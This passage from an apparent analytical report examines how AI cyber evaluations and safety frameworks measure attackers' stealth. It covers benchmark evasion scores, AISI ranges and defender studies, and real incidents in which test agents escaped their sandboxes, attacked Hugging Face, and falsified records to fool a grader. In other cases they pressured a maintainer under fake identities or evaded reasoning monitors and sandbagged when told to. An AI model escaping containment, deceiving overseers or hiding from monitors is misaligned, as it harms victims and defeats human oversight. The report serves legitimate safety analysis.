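| ShinyHunters-branded theft | Probably minutes to hours | No, the data stays copied |
| Ransomware | Under a day to about nine days | Services return in days to months, but stolen data stays copied |
| Clop's mass theft | Days to about seven weeks, plus a secret flaw | No, the data stays copied |
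| Bybit | Two to 17 days, at a supplier | Hardly at all, though Bybit replaced its customers' money |
| NotPetya | Five days to ten weeks, at a supplier | Companies rebuilt their systems, but files without backups were lost |

The order of the last three is uncertain because their ranges overlap. A slow response can also move an attack up the table, as with the 20-hour ransomware attack on a company that takes a day to respond.

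The two attacks at the bottom depended on stealth at a supplier rather than at the final victim. Bybit could not have seen the intruders at Safe, nor Maersk those at the maker of M.E.Doc, even with perfect monitoring of their own networks. To judge how much stealth such an attack needs, an evaluator has to include the time the attackers spend inside the supplier's network, which may begin weeks before the victim has anything to notice.

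## What do tests of AI models measure about stealth, and what have they found?

Evaluators usually give an AI model a few hours to carry out a simulated attack. That is long enough for some ransomware attacks, but spies such as the BRICKSTORM intruders may stay hidden for more than a year. A stealth result (any measurement of how well an AI system avoids detection in a test) is therefore more useful for judging the threat from fast ransomware attacks than from long-term spying.

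What the evaluators recorded also matters. In some tests, a model has to get past a single security tool. In others, it attacks a whole network, sometimes with a defender watching. Only the tests with a defender can show whether anyone noticed the attack. In one test, judges read a record of everything the model did and decide whether it was careful.

### Getting past a single tool

Evasion, which means avoiding or defeating the tools that detect or block attacks, is only one part of stealth, but evaluators can test it in small pieces. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, uses short challenges that cover evasion, network attacks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. A model passes a challenge by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Irregular runs each challenge several times and reports the average success rate.

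The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in February, and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a model released in September.

| Model | Evasion | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 52% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 86% | 72% |
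| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Evasion scores hardly changed while the other two scores reached 100%, but the February and September task sets may differ. Irregular used only a subset of its challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex and let it search the web, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests without access to the public internet. Irregular also ran the GPT-5.2 models with different software around them, which may be why GPT-5.2 Thinking beat its successor on network attack. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is more reliable because Irregular reports the two together. It also shows no real progress in evasion.

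Astra's success rate varied between evasion tasks, so its 52% average may not be its chance of getting past any given tool. It solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once and never failed in the other two groups, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. For the average to reach 52% with two zeros, there must have been at least five evasion tasks. If there were exactly five, Astra succeeded 87% of the time on the other three. A company whose defences resemble those three would be in much more danger than the average suggests.

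Astra also improved a great deal on longer tests, succeeding 59% of the time on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence. Astra got much better at sequencing without any measured gain in evasion. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, where weak evasion might matter more.

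### Networks where nobody is watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and measuring attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

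AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial systems, in 3 of 10.

These ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. The scoring also didn't penalize actions that would set off alerts, so a model that guesses a thousand passwords gets the same score as one that guesses correctly the first time. The results measure whether a model can complete an attack, and AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks. Many real victims have networks like that, including the utility in Littleton.

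AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according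 to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy is better evidence than The Last Ones about companies with good security controls. But getting past those controls doesn't show that a security team would have missed the attack. A control can block an attacker without anyone watching, and an attacker who gets past it can still set off an alert.

Speed can make up for some of that. In the simple model above, an attack that takes 5 hours and 18 minutes always succeeds against a defender who takes a day to evict an intruder, and succeeds about 66% of the time against the very fast defender.

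The second figure assumes that the AI makes no more noise per hour than a human intruder, which may be too generous to the AI. Suppose a human needs 20 hours for an attack and an AI takes the same actions in five. If each action is equally likely to give the attacker away, the AI runs four times the risk of detection in any given hour. Against the very fast defender, who evicts an intruder in a quarter of an hour, the human and the AI each succeed about a fifth of the time, so working faster gains almost nothing. If eviction takes five hours, the AI always finishes, while the human succeeds only 29% of the time. Speed helps this kind of attacker finish before it is evicted, but doesn't help it avoid detection.

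### Networks with a defender

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. Some tests already include defences that react to the attacker.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 15 scenarios in its own cyber range, giving it 16 attempts at each and counting a single success as a pass. The model passed 12 scenarios. It failed to solve as intended a scenario in which it had to get past detection tools to reach a goal, and in which setting off too many of the tools at once would lock it out temporarily. In some early runs, an oversight in the test setup let the model reach the goal by interfering with the alerting. It could no longer do this after OpenAI fixed the oversight.

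Sixteen failures don't rule out a modest ability. A model that succeeds on 17% of attempts would still fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time. The pass rule is also lenient, since a model with a 1-in-16 chance of success per attempt would pass 64% of the time. An attacker who needs one particular target may not get 16 independent attempts.

OpenAI acknowledges that its range does not yet represent hardened targets with monitoring that could disrupt the model. Its networks also contain fewer distractions than real ones, which makes the attack route easier to find. This could make stealth easier or harder, because the intruder also has less ordinary activity to hide among.

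OpenAI measures one aspect of stealth indirectly, through how consistently a model succeeds. An attacker who succeeds at the first attempt avoids the repeated failures that monitoring tools are designed to detect, so OpenAI treats consistency as a possible sign that a model can avoid discovery. On 34 challenges involving flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor. Fewer mistakes could plausibly make an attack quieter, but this test did not measure that.

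In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks and at most 55% of the time when AI agents were defending. In a simulated military network, a Claude Opus 4.6 defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company network, it did not stop the attack, but it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines lost by 45%.

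In *Synthetic APTs*, an overlapping team (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) then measured how long the attackers went unnoticed. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state hacking groups: three Russian or Chinese intelligence units known for espionage, one Russian unit known for sabotage, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation attacked a company network of about 20 machines and a military network of about 15. The team ran each attack twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with a much smaller model, for a total of 20 runs. The defender had half an hour to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

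| Network | Defender noticed | Defender never noticed | No usable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: attackers took 2 to 12 machines in every run | 7 runs | 3 runs | 0 runs |
| Military: defenders held or reached a stalemate in every run | 6 runs | 1 run | 3 runs |

These counts come from the study's run-by-run results. Its text mentions only three undetected attacks, but the results list four.

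In the 13 runs where the defender noticed the attack, detection took between eight minutes and just over two hours, with a median of half an hour. Detection made little difference to how far the attacker got. In the run with the fastest detection, the attacker then took over all 12 machines it could reach, including the defender's own. In the military network, one attacker went unnoticed but still made no progress, because the network's separate segments blocked it.

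Preparation mattered more. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the defenders' most useful step was changing the preset passwords on their security tools before the attack. This resembles the password resets in FlipIt, which can shut out an attacker whom nobody has noticed. When the Opus defender had also changed the passwords for the company's user accounts, the attackers took only two or three machines.

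The study may overstate how quickly a real company would recognise an attack. It counts an attack as detected at the first alert, log entry or defensive action, and by that standard Capita would count as having detected its intruder in eight minutes. The defenders were also AI agents that had no other work. But some of them made mistakes that a good security team would avoid, and one locked itself out of its own systems.

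The attackers used none of the traditional evasion methods, such as disguising their traffic or removing traces, although several of the groups they were imitating are known for them. But in 8 of the 10 company runs, they took over the defenders' own administration software to control more machines, which also hid their activity by making their commands look like routine maintenance. Balassone and colleagues leave open whether instructions that emphasise stealth would make the attackers harder to detect.

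The study also bears on whether an attacker can hide its identity. In the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques in each imitation appeared in the public profile of the group it was copying. Balassone and colleagues argue that this is close enough for investigators to blame the wrong state. They also say that the attacks were too generic to tell apart, because all five imitations began in the same way. These claims are somewhat in tension, but either would make it harder to identify the attacker, even if the victim noticed the attack within minutes.

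### Judging an agent's conduct

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests whether an AI agent behaves like a careful intruder when nobody tells it to hide. Its 14 small tasks are based on mistakes that AI agents had made during authorised searches for security flaws. Each task has a careful solution and a careless one. For example, to prove that it can add people to a shared workspace, an agent could carefully add a test account of its own or carelessly add a real person who has nothing to do with the test.

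The agent gets neutral instructions and at most 50 turns. Three AI models then read the full record of its actions and vote on whether it acted stealthily. Dawson and Wood collected 771 usable runs from eight models. The models solved the task in 68.4% of runs, and in 43.8% of runs they solved it in a way the judges considered stealthy. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest combined score, 53.8%.

The table shows five of the eight models. The last two columns are calculations from the published results.

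| Model | Solved | Solved and judged stealthy | The same, with each task weighted equally | Share of solutions judged stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53.8% | 45% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 52.5% | 44% | 57% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40.0% | 40% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 34.8% | 34% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 34.8% | 30% | 85% |

Weighting the tasks equally matters because the models attempted some tasks more often than others. Opus 4.8 made ten runs at each of the seven tasks where it had any stealthy success, and five to nine at each of the seven where it had none. Unequal numbers of runs bias the comparison unless the extra runs are spread evenly over the tasks, though Dawson and Wood say they don't bias it. Equal weighting cuts Opus 4.8's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra from 14 points to 5.

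Trinity and Nemotron had the highest shares of stealthy solutions among their successes, but this may be only because they solved tasks where stealth is easy. Of Trinity's 40 stealthy solutions, 33 came from four tasks on which the eight models together had stealthy success rates above 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is also hard to interpret, because the model ran with its reasoning switched off.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 were judges as well as models being tested. Any two of them agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, so the verdicts are fairly repeatable, but judges with similar training could share a mistaken idea of stealth. Dawson and Wood have not yet checked the verdicts against those of human experts.

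The judges also had to apply a very broad definition of stealth. Some of the six criteria concern getting noticed, such as setting off alarms or making unnecessary requests, while others concern damage or discretion, such as deleting data or mishandling passwords. In one task, the models proved they could get administrator access in 74% of runs, but they nearly always did it by making harmful changes to live data, and only 7% of runs were both successful and stealthy in the judges' view. Making such changes is a serious failing in an authorised tester, and a spy would also want to avoid it because somebody might notice. A ransomware gang intends to damage the victim's data, so these changes would be a problem for the gang only if they came too early.

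### Stealthy conduct and attacks that go unnoticed

StealthBench's judges see every command and its result, and their task is to find mistakes. The benchmark has no defender who might miss something, whereas a company's security staff see alerts and incomplete logs, and have other work to do.

Judges' ratings of an attacker's stealth can therefore differ from whether a defender detects the attack. In the military network that Balassone and colleagues used, one attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords without the defender noticing. A judge reading the record would almost certainly have called that reckless. Clifford Stoll, on the other hand, traced an intruder who had acted carefully. In 24.5% of StealthBench runs, the agent solved the task in a way that the judges did not consider stealthy, but this is not an estimate of how often a victim would catch the agent.

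StealthBench gives the models neutral instructions, so it measures how stealthy they are by default, not how well they could hide if they tried. Their default behavior is relevant when an agent attacks something without its user intending it, or when a criminal gives no thought to stealth. A competent spy would tell the agent to stay hidden. Such an instruction might improve the scores considerably, although Dawson and Wood report that agents made such mistakes in real security work even when instructed to avoid them.

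Hiding from a network's defenders is also different from hiding from the people who oversee the model. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. These results don't show that Astra could avoid a company's security software, which looks at activity on machines and networks. But because the model can do badly on purpose, a low evasion score is not conclusive evidence of low ability. OpenAI found this behaviour mainly under such instructions, so there is no particular reason to think that Astra held back in Irregular's tests.

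### Hours of testing and months of access

Most of these tests fit short attacks best.

| Test | What it records | Threats it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Whether a model gets past a particular control | Any attack that has to get past a similar control |
| AISI's ranges | Whether a model completes an attack on a network | Ransomware and fast theft, especially where the victim responds slowly |
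| OpenAI's scenario with detection tools | Whether a model reaches its goal without setting off too many defences | Fast attacks on victims with automatic blocking |
| Balassone and colleagues' runs | Time to the first sign of detection, and how many machines the attacker takes | Ransomware and fast theft where a defender is watching |
| StealthBench | Whether AI judges find an agent's default conduct careful | Attacks by agents that nobody has told to hide |

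Evaluators also need to know which part of an attack a test covers. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to rate how hard an attack scenario is for a human, usually from 0 to 10, with the skills needed to stay hidden rated separately at each step. In its worked example, which imitates APT29, a group in Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attacker first takes whatever is within reach, quickly and openly, and then sets up quiet, lasting access if the victim seems worth the effort.

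Moving to a second machine has a difficulty score of 3.4, and stealth adds almost nothing to it. A later, much easier step scores only 0.8, and stealth accounts for most of that. When the formula combines the skills a step needs, the hardest one largely determines the total. For example, a step that needs an exploit rated 3.0 and stealth rated 1.9 scores 3.2. An attack that needs hardly any stealth can therefore have a high overall score. Waiting a year between two steps also adds nothing to the score, unless the evaluators count the wait as a step.

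Balassone and colleagues stopped after six hours because the outcome was usually clear within two or three. That limit is reasonable for testing whether an attacker can take over a network, but a spy or saboteur would still have almost all of the wait ahead at that point.

Showing that a model can stay hidden for a year takes far more testing than showing it can stay hidden for the 20 hours of a typical ransomware attack. Suppose a model completes a series of six-hour runs without the defender noticing it, and the chance of detection is constant over time. After 15 such runs, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the model had at least an even chance of going unnoticed for 20 hours. To be equally confident about a year, the evaluator would need about 6,300 undetected runs, or more than four years of continuous testing.

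Even that would not be enough, because the chance of detection changes over time. In a real network, staff change passwords and replace equipment, security companies learn to recognise new tools, and another victim may publish what it found. A six-hour test includes almost none of this, however many times the evaluators repeat it.

It might be more practical to test the few occasions when a hidden intruder has to act. Volt Typhoon apparently acted only a few times in four years at one organisation. An intruder who has to make five such visits in a year needs an 87% chance of going unnoticed on each one to have even odds of getting through all five. Evaluators could establish with 95% confidence that the chance is at least 87% from 22 undetected visits in a row, each of which might take only hours. They would still have to estimate separately how likely the defender is to find the intruder's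 access between visits.

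## Have real intrusions by AI agents been noticed?

In the best-known cases, someone noticed the intrusion, but usually after the AI agents had taken data. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have discovered an intrusion before the company that supplied or ran the model did.

| Case | Who first recognised it | After how long | What gave it away | Did harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, disclosed August 2025 | Anthropic, as far as is known | Not published | Activity on the attacker's accounts | Yes |
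| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Anthropic | Not published | Sustained activity on the attackers' accounts | Yes, at a few of about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | About two days | Several alerts that looked suspicious together | Yes |
| Claude models under test, from April 2026 | Anthropic | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | A review of old test records | Yes |
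| AISI's tests, July 2026 | AISI | Up to about three days | Data leaving through an anonymity network | AISI found none |

### Two campaigns that Anthropic found

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into the networks, choose what to steal and write the ransom notes. It also disguised some of the attack tools so that antivirus software would not recognise them. The criminal needed to stay hidden only until the ransom notes went out. Anthropic closed the accounts when it found the operation. It has not said whether any victim noticed the intrusion before the demand arrived.

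In the second campaign, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude for espionage. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security company and testing clients' defences. This worked for a while, but their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect them in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected.

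By then the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Claude had gathered tens of thousands of internal records and compressed them for copying, and a human directed the final download. Anthropic has not published how long the group was inside any network.

These two cases don't show that providers detect attacks better than victims do. Anthropic disclosed both, and an attack that only the victim noticed would not have appeared in its reports.

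### The provider as a second place of detection

A company that hosts a model can see what an attacker asks the model to do, even if the victim sees nothing, but the signs may be faint. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic's systems received thousands of small, plausible security tasks, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. The targets saw commands that a busy engineer might run on any day. Only the long sequence of tasks looked like an intrusion. Irregular warns that attackers could divide the work among several providers, so that each would see only a fragment.

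Even moderately good monitoring by the provider could greatly reduce how much a spy collects. In the simple model above, an ordinary spy collects 21 days' worth of information on average, and one who is ten times harder for the victim to detect collects 201. Suppose the provider independently has a 5% chance each day of noticing the spy, and then warns the victim, who evicts the spy within a day. The averages fall to 11 and about 19 days' worth, so the stealthier spy collects less than twice as much as the ordinary one.

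The provider achieves less by closing an account without the warning. The attacker loses access to the model but keeps the stolen passwords, and can continue by hand or with another model.

Attackers who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers have no provider watching them, so only the victim or another outsider can catch them. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that security researchers have argued for months that open models are already good enough for real attacks. If those researchers are right, stealth towards the victim matters most for these attackers, whom providers also know the least about.

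Providers also learn little about a user's risk from a request for help with hiding. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had sought help with some form of evasion, and the highest-risk and lowest-risk users did so at roughly the same rate. The strongest marker of high risk was using the model to move between machines inside a network, which only 54 accounts did. That link exists partly because Anthropic's risk score gives such activities extra weight. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, so it may miss those who hid their purpose best.

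### A weekend inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and some of their tasks were impossible. They found a way online and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

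OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of Hugging Face's internal passwords to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours of gaining one such foothold, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and early on Monday they downloaded private source code. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

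Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests it was detected on Monday, about two days after the first leak. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped connect several signals that meant little separately.

Hugging Face's staff could have learned of the attack sooner. Kaspersky reports that the company's defences blocked many attempted intrusions over several days without anyone reacting, and that its system for connecting alerts detected the attack but failed to get people's attention. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. As at Capita, much of the dwell time probably passed after an alert had been raised but before anyone understood it.

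The agents did little damage for such deep access. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets. noze lists five datasets of test solutions among the material the agents reached. But a ransomware gang with the same access would have had most of Sunday to copy files and lock machines, without needing more stealth than these agents had.

The agents were not very stealthy. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment. But Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and was mapping out what it could do. The agents also disguised the contents of their messages so well that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, though the intrusion was still discovered.

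### Why OpenAI found out after its victim

OpenAI was best placed to observe these agents but recognised the attack later than Hugging Face did. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's own research network. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. Staff took the store offline, fixed the flaws they knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

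After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to the agents, which were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in a week earlier, but it learned the intruder's identity only because OpenAI investigated and told it.

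OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Both claims rest on tests OpenAI ran afterwards, knowing what had happened. They are plausible because the agents were running without those safeguards. However, staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue.

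The agents did try to deceive the program they thought would check how they had solved the task. They worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, so they were hiding their actions more from a grader than from a security team.

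### Claude models that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest was in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until 23 July. Anthropic's prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which Irregular supplied, left them connected.

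Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The models had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and finding pages that needed no password. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, taking login details and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. A scan that wide isn't stealthy, though each target would have received only a small part of it.

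In the remaining case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, which is quick by most standards. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, including one that a security company used to check such packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. Removing the package could not undo the theft of those details.

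Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September and found no attempt at concealment in any of the four.

### The disguise that raised an alarm

AISI discovered its own incident within days. It was testing seven models on cyber ranges, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions, between 25 and 28 July.

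In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

The agent had sent its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Using Tor to hide from GitHub had made the agent conspicuous to AISI, so hiding from one observer can make an agent easier for another to detect.

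AISI acknowledges that it was relying on general security monitoring, and that a system built to monitor the tests in real time could have caught the behaviour sooner. It found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

### Weak defenders and stealthy attackers

An intruder can go unnoticed because it hides well or because nobody is looking. The companies whose systems Claude entered had weak passwords and exposed pages, so they might well have missed a clumsy human intruder too. Their failure to notice Claude is therefore poor evidence that it is stealthy.

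AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a separate exercise that allows a better comparison. For two weeks, staff had several models attack a staging copy of the institute's own cloud platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route to it for under £150.

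A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. An evaluator with only the basic system might have called the agents undetectable, even though some were behaving aggressively. AISI did not report how quickly the more advanced system raised alerts or what share of the activity it missed.

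In the simple model, the detection rate h therefore depends on both the attacker and the defender. An evaluator could estimate the attacker's contribution by running a deliberately noisy attack on the same network. If the defender misses that too, the fact that an AI model went unnoticed there is almost no evidence of its stealth.

### Cases that nobody has counted

Five disclosures are too few to estimate how often victims notice AI agents. Like the dwell-time figures, they exclude intrusions that nobody found. They also exclude any that were found but not announced.

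The 2026 cases also came from tests in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. No human attacker was directing them, and most of the agents did not appear to be trying to hide from the organisations they entered. The cases may understate how long a model could stay unnoticed if a skilled operator told it to be careful, and how often providers would catch the same behaviour in ordinary use.

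Victims may have noticed other AI-run intrusions without realising that an AI was involved, because a login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an AI uses it. The Hugging Face intrusion involved thousands of actions spread across many short-lived machines, which made an automated attacker easy to suspect. If the agent had needed only 50 steps, investigators might have attributed the intrusion to humans.

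## How do safety frameworks and risk models count stealth?

AI developers' safety frameworks define in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection. OpenAI can place a model at either of its two cyber danger levels without evidence that the model can hide. Researchers who estimate risk in money do consider detection, but they usually treat avoiding it as one step of an attack, or as part of the other steps, and leave out how long the attacker has to stay hidden.

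### What OpenAI's thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Each level's definition gives two ways to reach it.

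| Level | What the model can do | Is stealth required? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Only if the target would stop a noisy attack |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | No |
| Critical | Develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help | No |
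| Critical | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Only if the target would stop a noisy attack |

The table of thresholds refers to stealth only indirectly, through the word "hardened", which it does not explain. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes a hardened target as one with defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model if they detected it. Someone attacking such a target has to hide or finish before anyone responds.

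Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI did make secrecy a condition of one risk it is still studying, a model that speeds up work on a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That condition makes sense for a state that needs years to build a bomb and expects other countries to intervene if they find out. It would suit cyberattacks less well, because a worm like WannaCry doesn't need to stay undetected for any length of time.

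OpenAI also tracks a danger closely only if its harm is immediate or infeasible to remedy. A worm meets this test, and so does a power cut that a saboteur spent years preparing. Long-term spying fits it less well, because the harm builds up month by month and evicting the intruder can prevent further harm. The framework therefore gives more weight to attacks whose harm detection can't undo, whether or not OpenAI intended this. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and gives lower barriers to entry and greater impact as examples.

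### The December 2025 wording

OpenAI described the High level differently in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). There, a High model can either develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

Under the formal definition, the model must automate an attack, but the attack can be noisy. Under the December wording, the model need only assist, but the intrusion is expected to be stealthy. A model that ran noisy ransomware attacks from start to finish could therefore be High under the formal definition but not under this part of the December wording. A model that helped a skilled spy stay hidden, without automating anything, could be High only under the December wording. The December wording also sets a higher bar for exploits, because unknown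 flaws in well-defended systems are closer to the formal Critical level than to the "operationally relevant" flaws that are enough for High.

OpenAI returned to the formal wording when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, so the December version probably describes the attacks OpenAI was worried about rather than setting a test that models have to pass.

### Three skills and an "and/or"

For that assessment, OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm through either High route. It found that every incident required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and consistency, "allowing the attacker to scale damage and/or avoid discovery".

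The "and/or" means that avoiding discovery is not always necessary, since some attackers did severe harm through scale alone. OpenAI does not name the incidents, but NotPetya would fit, because its exploits kept working on more machines even after the attack was obvious. It did about $10 billion of damage, far below the hundreds of billions in the framework's definition of "severe harm", so OpenAI was probably using the term more loosely here.

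Consistency also means different things for different attackers. A worm needs an exploit that works on thousands of computers, while a spy needs to avoid mistakes that set off alerts. An agent that always gets in by guessing a thousand passwords at each company is consistent enough for mass theft, but it may be hopeless at spying.

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor lacked the consistency required for the High capability level. But on the web-application challenges OpenAI used to measure consistency, the new model scored only three percentage points higher, or about three attempts out of 102. The improvement on OpenAI's cyber range was much larger, from 53% of scenarios to 80%. That is better evidence that the new model was more capable, but neither result shows that it was stealthier.

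### Two decisions without strong evasion results

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model met OpenAI's minimum on all three main tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High. It failed the scenario with detection tools and passed only about half of Irregular's evasion tests.

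OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra a level higher. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, for reasons that all concerned finding and exploiting flaws.

OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break into it. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges it should not have had. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any of the seven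 hardest. Whether these results amount to "many" hardened critical systems is a matter of judgement.

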